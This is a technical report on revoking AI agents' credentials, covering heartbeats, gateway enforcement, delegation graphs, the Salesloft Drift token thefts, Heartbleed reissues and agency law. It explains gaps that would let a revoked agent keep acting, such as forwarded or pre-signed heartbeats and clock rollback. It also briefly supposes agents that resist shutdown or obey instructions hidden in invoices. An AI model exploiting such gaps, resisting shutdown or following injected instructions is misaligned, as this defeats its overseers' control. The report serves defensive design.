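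The cryptography is fast. A full check took 0.156 milliseconds on a laptop-class processor, and a test server handled more than 18,000 requests a second. The time per check hardly changed between 10 and 10,000 agents, but a deeper hierarchy means the verifier has to check more signatures. In five software tasks, where the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model, heartbeats added 0.71% to the total running time. Sending heartbeats to a thousand children every ten seconds takes about 17 kilobytes a second.

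Lost heartbeats can stop legitimate agents. In a simulation of 100 children over 100 intervals, Deochake found that losing 10% of heartbeats caused the verifier to deny 0.15% of legitimate requests, and losing 30% raised that to 1.24%. With independent losses of 10%, a child has a one in 10,000 chance of missing four heartbeats in a row, so most denials at that level probably involved children that missed their first heartbeat and had no earlier one to use. Giving children three heartbeats in advance reduced the rate to 0.01%.

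In practice, heartbeats are often lost together. If the connection between the parent and its children breaks, every heartbeat stops at once, and the whole group loses access about 40 seconds later.

### Copied keys and lost contact

Stopping the parent ends its heartbeats only if nobody else has its heartbeat key. A thief with this key can keep signing heartbeats indefinitely after the company stops the real parent, and the payment service will accept them. The same happens if an engineer copies the parent with its key and then stops only the original. To stop the copy, the company must tell the payment service to reject the parent's public key, so revocation again depends on a message arriving over a network. Deochake acknowledges this and recommends keeping the heartbeat key in secure hardware.

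Even if hardware prevents the key from being stolen, an attacker who briefly controls the parent could use the hardware to sign heartbeats for future intervals, then store them and use each one when its interval arrives. Signing a day's supply of 8,640 heartbeats would take about half a second at the speed Deochake measured in software. Deochake advises operators to prepare heartbeats only a short time ahead, but a hijacked parent could ignore this advice, so the hardware itself would have to block signing for distant intervals.

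Deochake's design also does not reliably revoke a single child. The parent stops sending heartbeats to that child and continues sending them to its siblings. But all the children receive the same heartbeat, so a sibling can forward it to the excluded child, whose requests will then pass all four checks again. Naming the recipient in each heartbeat would prevent this, but each child would then need a separately signed heartbeat.

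The design cannot distinguish a revoked parent from one that has lost its network connection. In both cases, the last heartbeat is too old, so the payment service refuses the payment. Deochake accepts this as the safe outcome and suggests sending heartbeats by two routes or allowing a grace period. Each extra interval of grace adds ten seconds to the revocation delay, so three would extend it from 40 seconds to 70.

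If the clock of the verifier, here the payment service, runs 30 seconds slow, a revoked child can act for up to 70 seconds. If it runs fast, the service may reject a legitimate child whose latest heartbeat is a few seconds old. Keeping clocks accurate is usually easier than keeping networks running, but an attacker who can turn back the service's clock can reuse old heartbeats.

### Delivered but not enforced

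Methods that send a revocation notice have a different problem, because a notice can arrive without having any effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied gateways, which are programs that check an agent's authority before passing its request to a tool. A gateway often keeps a stored copy of that authority so that it does not have to ask the issuer each time. Their contract for a revocation has six stages:

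- **C0:** the issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** the issuer's system queues a signed notice.
- **C2:** the receiving server acknowledges the notice.
- **C3:** that server verifies and stores it.
- **C4:** every gateway installs the block and returns a receipt.
- **C5:** no forbidden action takes effect through any gateway during a stated period.

Under the contract, the revocation is complete only if C0, C4 and C5 all hold. The other stages show progress but are not enough on their own. Suppose two cases have identical records up to C3. In one, the server passes the notice to every gateway. In the other, its connection to one gateway is broken, and an agent uses that gateway to change a file. A program that reads only the records up to C3 must give the same answer in both cases, so it cannot reliably report whether the revocation has worked.

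Liu and colleagues tested this on 16 machines using Keycloak, an open-source system for managing logins. Two servers each passed notices on to four gateways. The researchers blocked one server's connections to its gateways, but that server continued to receive and store notices. They then sent 225 requests that the gateways should have refused. In each of 30 trials, the four isolated gateways accepted all 112 requests sent to them, and every request changed a file or a database. After the researchers restored the connections and repeated the requests, the gateways refused every one. A second set of 30 trials on new machines gave the same results.

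The share of requests accepted, 49.78%, reflects how many requests the researchers assigned to the isolated gateways, not how often such faults occur. Keycloak had correctly recorded the notice as delivered, so a retry rule based on acknowledgements would not have sent it again or repaired the fault.

Another test used an agent that chose its own actions, running GPT-4.1 mini on ten tasks. When the gateways had installed the block, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, all of which failed. When the notice stopped at the server, the agent made 344 further calls, which caused 145 changes to files or databases. The number of calls differs partly because an agent whose requests fail may give up early.

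The researchers' monitoring program collects the receipts and independent records of what happened to the files and databases. In eight scenarios, treating C3 as completion gave the wrong result seven times. Waiting for C4 gave the wrong result five times, for example because an action had already taken effect before a late receipt arrived. The full contract gave no wrong results, but the researchers wrote both the contract and the scenarios. The contract also covers only the gateways on its list, so if an administrator has forgotten one, the monitor can report success while that gateway still accepts requests.

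### Work already in progress

Requests that a gateway accepted before it installed the block may still be waiting to be processed. Suppose the payment service has 500 of the invoice agent's orders waiting when it learns of the revocation, and it processes ten a second. If it checks the agent's certificate only when an order arrives, it will keep paying for another 50 seconds. Checking again just before each payment would let it stop at once.

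The company has less control over an order it has already passed to a bank. For example, a remote worker could still complete the cancelled purchase that Zhu and Wang describe. Revoking the agent's credential doesn't cancel the order at the bank or return the money, so the company needs another way to do one or the other.

Interrupting a request that is already running may be dangerous. If the request has taken money from one account and not yet added it to another, stopping it leaves the accounts wrong. The software can instead check the agent's authority between steps, and finish or reverse the current step before it stops. A step that takes ten minutes can then delay the revocation by up to ten minutes.

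Open connections cause a similar delay. Firefox, for example, checks its revocation data when it opens a new connection. A service that checks an agent's certificate only then may keep accepting requests over the same connection for hours. The company can limit this by closing the agent's connections when it revokes the certificate, or by making every connection expire.

C5 would in principle detect all these kinds of late effects, because it depends on what happens to the files or accounts and not on when a gateway accepted the request. But the calls in the tests came after the revocation, so the results do not show how often requests made before a revocation complete after it.

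### Refusing or accepting when the status is unknown

When the payment service cannot check whether a certificate is still valid, it can refuse the payment (failing closed) or accept it (failing open). Web browsers have mostly failed open. Helme describes how software that could not complete an OCSP check would continue anyway. Failing open keeps websites available when a status server breaks, but it gives little protection against an attacker who controls the victim's network connection, because the attacker can block the check.

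One attempt to make websites fail closed has the website fetch its own signed OCSP answer and send it to visitors with its certificate. The certificate can include an instruction to reject the site if this answer is missing. Few website owners wanted this because, as Helme explains, it made their sites depend on a status server that somebody else ran.

Deochake argues that failing closed is the right default for agents that could do irreversible harm. The paper contrasts heartbeats with introspection, which it describes as failing open. But a service that uses introspection can be designed to fail open or closed. For example, a payment service can refuse a payment if the issuer doesn't reply.

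The better choice depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the credential has been revoked, given that the check failed. Let L be the loss from accepting a revoked credential and D the cost of refusing a valid one. Refusing is cheaper on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × D

If a forged payment would lose $100,000 and delaying a genuine one would cost $50, the service should refuse whenever p is above about 0.05%. If the agent is only requesting a price list, and misuse would cost $1 while a delay would still cost $50, the service should accept unless p is above about 98%. The overall share of revoked certificates may be a poor estimate of p, because someone with a revoked credential has a reason to make the check fail.

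Payments often allow a third choice, which is to hold the order until the check succeeds. A supplier can usually wait an hour for its money. The payment service could also hold large orders and accept small ones based on its last successful check, as long as it limits the total amount it accepts this way. Otherwise a thief could split one large payment into many small ones.

Failing closed can block many legitimate requests if checks often fail. Liu and colleagues compared simplified models of ten methods across 1,000 gateways. When 20% of gateways could not get revocation news by the usual route, checking each request and refusing on error caused a 20% loss of legitimate service and needed 600 messages per gateway. Combining direct notices with a separate repair route needed about eight messages per gateway and caused no such loss, while each gateway wrongly accepted fewer than one request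 on average. When 50% of gateways were cut off from the usual route, the combination still worked but exceeded the researchers' preset limit on messages. A second route for revocation news can therefore reduce how often gateways must choose between refusing and accepting requests they cannot check, but it cannot help a gateway that has lost every connection.

### Short lifetimes and long-running agents

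Short-lived credentials fail closed, meaning an agent loses access if it fails to renew them before they expire. This is awkward for an agent that works for days. An agent with five-minute tokens needs 864 of them for a three-day task. If each renewal had an independent 0.1% chance of failing and the agent never retried, it would have about a 58% chance of losing access before it finished (1 − 0.999⁸⁶⁴).

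Retrying helps with isolated failures but not with an outage at the issuer. If agents renew five-minute tokens halfway through their lifetime, some will lose access two and a half minutes into an outage, and all will have lost it after five. Longer-lived tokens would survive the outage, but revocation would also take longer. For agents that read and write ordinary files, an hour may be a reasonable compromise. For the invoice agent, five minutes is easier to justify because its payments can wait.

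To renew its token without a person's help, the agent needs a longer-lived credential, such as a private key or a refresh token (a secret that the issuer exchanges for new access tokens). Anyone who steals this credential can also renew the token. The arrangement is still an improvement because only the issuer has to accept the credential. Once the issuer revokes it, the next renewal fails, and the issuer doesn't have to notify any other service.

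This works only if the issuer decides at each renewal whether the agent should still have a credential. A program that signs a new token for any agent with a valid key will also sign one for an agent whose memory has been corrupted. Web certificates can similarly be renewed on old evidence. Let's Encrypt currently lets a website owner reuse proof of control over a web address for 30 days, and will reduce this to seven hours by 2028. An agent's issuer could likewise require a recent check of the agent's configuration, or confirmation that its task is still open.

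Agents may also spend long periods waiting. If the invoice agent asks a manager to approve a payment on Friday and gets the answer on Monday, its token will have expired long before then. The agent can save its work and request a new token on Monday instead of renewing its token all weekend. The issuer can then check whether anyone has changed or revoked the agent in the meantime.

A credential that expires in the middle of a task can leave the task incomplete. If a purchasing agent has reserved goods but loses access before paying, the supplier may hold the goods and charge for the delay. To prepare for this, the company could give the agent a separate, longer-lived credential that lets it cancel existing reservations but not make new ones or spend money.

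## How much to revoke, and when to issue a new credential

The company has to decide which credentials to revoke. Suppose it runs 1,000 agents on one model, each with its own certificate, and 50 of them are copies of the invoice agent. If one copy starts paying the wrong account, the company could revoke one certificate, 50 or all 1,000. Revoking too few leaves faulty agents running, while revoking too many stops agents that were working properly.

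### Matching the scope to the cause

| Cause | Who should lose access | Harm from revoking more widely |
|---|---|---|
| A thief has one copy's key | That key, and anything the thief could have obtained with it | The other 49 copies stop paying genuine invoices |
| One copy has false data in its memory | That copy, and any agent that received the false data from it | Copies with sound memories stop, and staff waste time examining them |
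| The invoice agent's prompt or tools are faulty | All 50 copies, and any descendants that inherited the faulty part | The other 950 agents stop |
| The shared model has a flaw | All 1,000 agents lose the permissions that the flaw makes dangerous | Harmless work stops in every department at once |
| The owner is dishonest | All 1,000 agents, and any the owner tries to register later | Honest owners who use the same model or hosting company lose their agents too |

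Timing complicates the first two cases. After a theft, the company should disable any sub-agents that the thief created with the stolen key. If it doesn't know when the theft happened, it can't distinguish these from the sub-agents that the real agent created, so it has to disable them all. It can restore the genuine ones fairly soon, since nothing is wrong with their software.

When an agent's memory is corrupted, the company needs to know when the false data arrived. If a forged invoice planted a false bank account number on Tuesday, copies made on Wednesday will have it, unlike those made on Monday. The agent may also have passed the number to agents it did not create, so the company can't rely only on a list of the agent's descendants to find every affected agent.

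Revoking whole credentials is usually excessive when the flaw is in the model. If the model obeys instructions hidden in invoices, the company can suspend its agents' permission to pay and let them keep drafting replies for a person to check. Other companies' agents may have the same flaw, but their credentials come from different issuers, so nobody can suspend all the agents at once.

In their work on agent infrastructure, Chan and colleagues leave open when an issuer should revoke an agent's certificate, but they expect agent IDs to make it easier to act against only the agents causing harm.

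### Revoking a single delegation

An agent with authority from several sources can keep working after one source is withdrawn. Suppose the invoice agent and a purchasing agent both delegate to a lookup agent, which checks suppliers' details, and the lookup agent delegates to a translation agent. The company then decides that the invoice agent no longer needs lookups. Under the rule that *VERA* proposed in August 2026, the company revokes only the invoice agent's delegation to the lookup agent. The lookup agent still has authority from the purchasing agent, so it and the translation agent keep working.

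*VERA* represents delegations as a graph, with an arrow from each parent to its child. Some points in the graph are roots, meaning parties whose authority the verifiers already accept, such as the company itself. An agent is authorised if at least one chain of unrevoked arrows connects it to a root. Revoking an arrow e in a graph G therefore disables

reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

where reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a root and the backslash means "except those in". The calculation has three steps:

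1. Start at the roots, follow every unrevoked arrow and list the agents reached.
2. Remove arrow e and make the list again.
3. Disable the agents that are on the first list but not on the second.

In the example, both lists contain all four agents, so no agent loses access. The calculation took about two milliseconds for a graph of 2,000 agents.

If the company revokes several links together, it must remove them all before making the second list. Suppose it withdraws both links to the lookup agent. Software that checked each withdrawal separately, with the other link still in place, would disable nobody, although the lookup agent has no authority left. In nearly 40,000 simulated sets of two to four links, checking the links separately missed at least one agent about 21% of the time. This mistake is most likely in an emergency, when a company revokes many links at once.

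A verifier in another company may not have the whole graph, so the issuer can send it a list of disabled agents with supporting evidence. A dishonest issuer might leave out an agent's second parent to make the agent appear cut off. To prevent this, each agent's operator signs a list of the delegations the agent has accepted. In one test, the prototype rejected all 40 forgeries of this kind. Checking the evidence for 2,000 agents took almost half a second, but a verifier does this once per revocation, not at every request.

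The main test in *VERA* used 25 small set-ups in LangGraph, a tool for building agents, and withdrew 1,960 links one at a time. Disabling every descendant gave the intended result for only 35.7% of the links, because it also stopped agents that had another source of authority. Confining the revocation to one organisation's records gave the intended result for 49.0%, and failed in all 880 cases where an agent in another organisation should have lost access. *VERA*'s method gave the intended result every time, but the same rule defined both the method and the intended result, so the perfect score shows only that the program follows the rule.

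These set-ups were purpose-built, so they can't show how common shared agents are. A survey of 28 LangGraph applications written by other developers is slightly better evidence. Of the 47 graphs extracted from them, 31 contained a component with more than one parent. However, the graphs show which parts of a program can call one another, not which parts have granted permission to others.

*VERA* assumes that one parent's approval is enough. If the company requires both parents' approval, withdrawing either link should disable the lookup agent. The parents may also have granted different permissions. If only the invoice agent allowed the lookup agent to read bank details, withdrawing the invoice agent's link should end that permission and leave the others in place. The company therefore has to repeat the calculation for each permission.

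### Disabling every descendant

As with merged agents, the reason for the revocation matters. If the invoice agent was compromised, it may have sent the lookup agent false data or hidden instructions, and the purchasing agent's approval does not remove them. *VERA* accepts that withdrawing all of an agent's authority may be appropriate after a key compromise.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue for a broader cut-off in *Law at the Speed of AI*. In the legal registry they propose, revoking an agent invalidates every credential derived from it, so its sub-agents lose their authority without separate instructions. The grounds for revocation would include a breach of contract, an unauthorised learning update and unregistered copying. They want the cut-off to work even if an agent resists shutdown or has many sub-agents that somebody would otherwise have to stop one by one. A copy made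 outside the system has no derived credential to revoke. Services that admit only registered agents would refuse it, but other services might not.

The two rules conflict only if one credential covers both delegations. If the invoice agent and the purchasing agent each give the lookup agent a separate credential, invalidating everything derived from the first credential leaves the second valid. A company that issues a separate credential for each delegation can revoke just one when it withdraws a permission. After a compromise, it can revoke one and suspend the other until somebody has examined the lookup agent.

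Where stopping an agent completely would cause serious loss, Blycha and colleagues would narrow its permissions instead. They would also let contracting parties agree in advance on notice periods and time to fix a breach. This is reasonable for a missed report, but giving notice after a theft would only give the thief more time.

Either rule works only if services learn of the revocation. Revocation across delegation chains is "largely unsolved", according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. Part of the difficulty is that some tokens let the holder create a narrower version without contacting the issuer. If the invoice agent makes such a token for the lookup agent, which makes another for the translation agent, the issuer may not know that either exists. South recommends standards for sending security notices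 between organisations, including a direct command to end a specific account's session.

Since notices may arrive late, South also suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows. A token for 20 lookups limits the damage, however fast the agent works. But somebody has to keep the count, and if five services count separately, a copied token could allow 100 lookups.

South distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, which removes the agent's registration and its permissions from every connected system. If the company revokes a compromised agent's credentials but leaves its account in place, an attacker may be able to use the account again.

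### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its maker, Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' accounts with other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker gained access to Salesloft's source-code account on GitHub between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

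From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used these tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) conclude in Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the attacker mainly wanted to find more credentials. The attacker searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys.

One affected customer, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, traced the attacker's first login to 12 August (Cloudflare, 2025). After days of exploring, the attacker copied the text of the company's support cases on 17 August in just over three minutes. A revocation that took effect five minutes after the copying began would have been too late to stop it.

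On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce, including refresh tokens. Every customer's connection stopped, whether or not the attacker had used it. Salesloft asked administrators to log in and reconnect, and said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected.

On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email. The attacker had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection. Larsen and colleagues now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

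Salesforce also disabled Drift's connections to Salesforce and to two of its other products, Slack and Pardot. As a precaution, it then cut off Salesloft's main sales software, although Salesloft reported no sign of malicious activity there. Customers could no longer import Salesforce records, log their activity in Salesforce or see sales forecasts. Salesloft's other AI agents kept running, some on Salesforce data from before the disconnection. When the companies restored the link in September, customers had to reconcile their records before synchronising them again.

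Salesloft announced on 2 September that it would take Drift offline, as Salesforce Ben reported, then did so on 5 September and restored it on 16 September. Salesloft invalidated all the affected tokens by replacing the central keys that Drift used for OAuth. It could not do this for customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys, so they had to revoke each key themselves in those services. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed they were affected.

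The first revocation came two days after the known Salesforce thefts ended, and two customers, Cloudflare and Workday, did not learn of the problem until 23 August. But the request to reconnect came too early. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, so administrators who reconnected on 20 August put new tokens into a system that nobody had yet secured. Salesloft saw no evidence of continuing malicious activity at that stage, but it had not established how the attacker got in.

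Cloudflare searched the stolen support cases and found 104 of its own API tokens in the text. None of them derived from Drift's token, so no delegation graph would have listed them, and neither *VERA*'s rule nor a rule covering every descendant would have included them. Cloudflare replaced all 104, although it found no sign of misuse. It also disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account and reconnected them one by one with new secrets. After a theft like this, a company has to check everything the agent could read as well as everything the agent had delegated.

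### Mistaken revocations

Automatic revocation can stop a thief sooner, but it can also cut off legitimate agents. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a system that planted a fake key and revoked the access of any agent that used it. A legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, used it instead and lost its access.

Even an accurate alarm will mostly flag innocent agents if few agents are compromised. Suppose ten agents out of 10,000 are compromised, and the alarm detects nine of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 109 agents, about 100 of them innocent. If each flagged agent has 20 sub-agents and the company disables those too, it will stop about 2,000 more agents by mistake.

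There is a good case for suspending a credential automatically and having a person review the suspension soon afterwards and decide whether to revoke the credential permanently. The issuer should record what triggered the alarm, because an owner cannot contest a mistaken suspension without knowing the reason for it. If an agent's work is urgent, suspending only its dangerous permissions can also save time.

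### Lifting a suspension or issuing a new credential

When the issuer lifts a suspension, the agent's existing credential becomes valid again, and nobody has to distribute a new key. *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026), a design for registering and finding agents, treats suspension and recovery separately from permanent deactivation. Lifting the suspension is appropriate if the alarm was false, or if someone has corrected the agent's memory and the key was never exposed. If a thief may have copied the key, lifting the suspension would restore the thief's access too.

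The issuer should keep a record of when each suspension begins and ends. Otherwise, an agent could sign a payment order while suspended and submit it after the suspension ends, and a payment service that checks only the current status would accept it. The service should instead reject the order or ask for a new one.

After a leak, the agent needs an independent new key and a fresh identity check. After a faulty update, the old key may still be secret, but issuing a new key and requiring it for all payments stops any old version still running from paying. If the company has revoked an ancestor, the agent may also need a fresh grant, because a new key does not change its lineage.

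Somebody has to fix the cause, whatever it is, then issue the new credential and revoke the old one. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library that became public in April 2014, let an attacker read parts of a server's memory, possibly including its private key, without leaving a trace. Website owners therefore had to repair the software, generate a new key, obtain a new certificate and revoke the old one, but they often failed to complete these steps.

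Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, studied certificates from the million most popular websites. Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, more than 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced and more than 87% had not been revoked. Many owners who obtained a new certificate had evidently left the old one valid, so anyone with the old key could still impersonate the site. Revocations fell sharply at weekends, even just after the announcement, which suggests the work depended on people being in the office.

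*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) found that only about 10% of the sites still vulnerable about two days after the announcement replaced their certificates within the next month. Of those that did, 14% kept the same private key and so gained no protection. All the sites in this sample had been slow to repair their software, which may partly explain why a smaller proportion replaced their certificates than in the other study.

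Automatic renewal should make replacement easier for agents than it was for websites in 2014. But renewal software can repeat the same mistakes by keeping the old key, or by requesting a new certificate before anyone has repaired the agent. After a serious incident, the issuer should pause automatic renewal for the affected agents until they have new keys.

### Who should approve the return

Neither the agent nor the person whose mistake caused the revocation should be able to approve the agent's return to service. If a key was stolen, approval from an administrator who can identify the genuine machine may be enough. If the agent's memory was corrupted, somebody needs to examine its notes, and if its prompt was faulty, whoever reviews configuration changes needs to give approval. If the model was at fault, the finance director could restore the permission to pay after seeing the test results.

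A supplier can't approve its own access to a customer's data. Salesloft could repair Drift, but each customer's administrator had to log in to Salesforce to authorise a new connection. Requiring each customer's approval spreads the work among many people and lets any customer refuse. It also relies on customers to judge whether the supplier has fixed the problem, usually with less information than the supplier has.

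Approval takes much longer when the revocation was too broad. If the company revokes all 1,000 agents and each review takes ten minutes, restoring them takes about 167 hours of staff time. The company can reduce this time by restoring one tested configuration at a time, but agents whose memories differ still need separate checks.

Approval inside the company does not protect against a dishonest owner, because the owner controls the reviewers. Blycha and colleagues propose that the registrar, who knows which person is behind each agent, refuse to register new agents for anyone whose earlier agents it has revoked. The public could search their registry by agent but not by the owner's name, so a supplier would depend on the registrar to recognise a returning owner. A banned owner might also find somebody else to register in their place.

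### Incident history and reputation

If an agent's record starts over with each new credential, an owner can erase a bad history by asking for a new key. The new credential should therefore link to the old one, and the history should stay with the agent's persistent identifier. If the owner replaces the agent altogether, the history should also be available under the owner's identity.

An incident can belong in the record without being evidence against the agent. If a thief made 30 forged payments with the agent's key, the record should show all 30 and attribute them to the theft. They may be evidence that the owner guarded the key badly, but not that the agent misjudges invoices. If the agent itself approved 30 forged invoices, a new key doesn't correct the fault, and the incidents remain relevant until somebody does.

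If an agent has paid 10,000 invoices correctly and the company then replaces the agent's model, the old results are evidence about the company's other checks, but not much evidence about the new model's judgement. A payment service that raises spending limits for reliable agents should start again from a lower limit after the change, and could keep separate results for each model and configuration.

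Copying can also multiply a good reputation. If the company forks the agent into ten successors and each inherits the record of 10,000 correct payments, a supplier might offer each one 1,000 units of credit. The supplier could then lose 10,000 units by relying on one agent's record. To avoid this, the supplier could give the successors one shared credit limit until they have records of their own.

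### Checking old signatures

The company may need to check a payment order years after revoking the agent's certificate, for example during an audit or a dispute with a supplier. If its software checks only whether the certificate is valid today, every old order will fail. In *VERA*, a link counts as revoked at time t only if the log contains a revocation dated t or earlier, so an order from March can still pass after a revocation in June.

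To make this possible, the company has to keep the old public key, the certificate, the chain of delegations and the dated revocation, but it can destroy the private key. De-provisioning should remove the agent's permissions without deleting the records that show what it was once allowed to do.

The date inside an order is not reliable, because a thief can write an earlier date and sign it. The payment service should record when it received each order, in a log the agent can't change. *VERA*'s revocation log includes digests of its own history, so a verifier who has seen an earlier version can tell if somebody later removes or replaces entries. Blycha and colleagues' registry would also publish the dates it replaced or withdrew its own signing keys, and keep old algorithms available for checking old records.

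A key may leak before the issuer revokes its certificate. Suppose the key leaked between 3 and 10 March, and the issuer revoked the certificate on 10 March. The signatures on orders that the payment service received before 3 March are still good evidence that the agent signed them. For orders received between 3 and 10 March, the company needs other evidence, such as a matching invoice and delivery note. The issuer should therefore record the earliest possible date of the leak as well as the date of the revocation.

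### When the owner is still bound

A company that revokes an agent's credential may still be bound by deals the agent makes afterwards. Blycha and colleagues point out that, in the law of agency, ending an agent's authority does not by itself end its apparent authority. A principal (someone who authorises another to act for them) who has presented an agent as authorised can still be bound to someone who relies on this and deals with the agent in good faith, without notice that its authority has ended.

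In the English case of Drew v Nunn (1879), a man had presented his wife as having authority to buy on his behalf. He then became insane, which ended her actual authority. A trader who did not know this kept supplying her, and the court held the husband liable for the goods.

Suppose a purchasing agent has ordered from the same supplier every week for a year. The company revokes its credential at 9:00, but the agent keeps running and emails another order at 9:05. If the supplier has never checked the agent's credentials and nobody has told it of the revocation, it can reasonably argue that the company must pay. Courts would have to decide how far the rule applies to software, which is not a legal person. An order from a thief with a stolen key raises a different question, because the company never presented the thief as its agent.

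Blycha and colleagues would reduce the risk by contract. A supplier could agree to check the agent's authority before accepting each order, and to be treated as notified of a revocation as soon as the registry records it. A supplier that ignored a failed check would find it hard to argue that it had reasonably relied on the agent. The contract could also settle who bears the loss from orders placed before the revocation reached the supplier.

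These terms bind only the parties that agreed to them. Legislation would have to determine whether a registry entry counts as notice to anyone else. Until it does, a company that revokes a purchasing agent should also write to the suppliers the agent has dealt with. The agent's order records are the best list of these suppliers.
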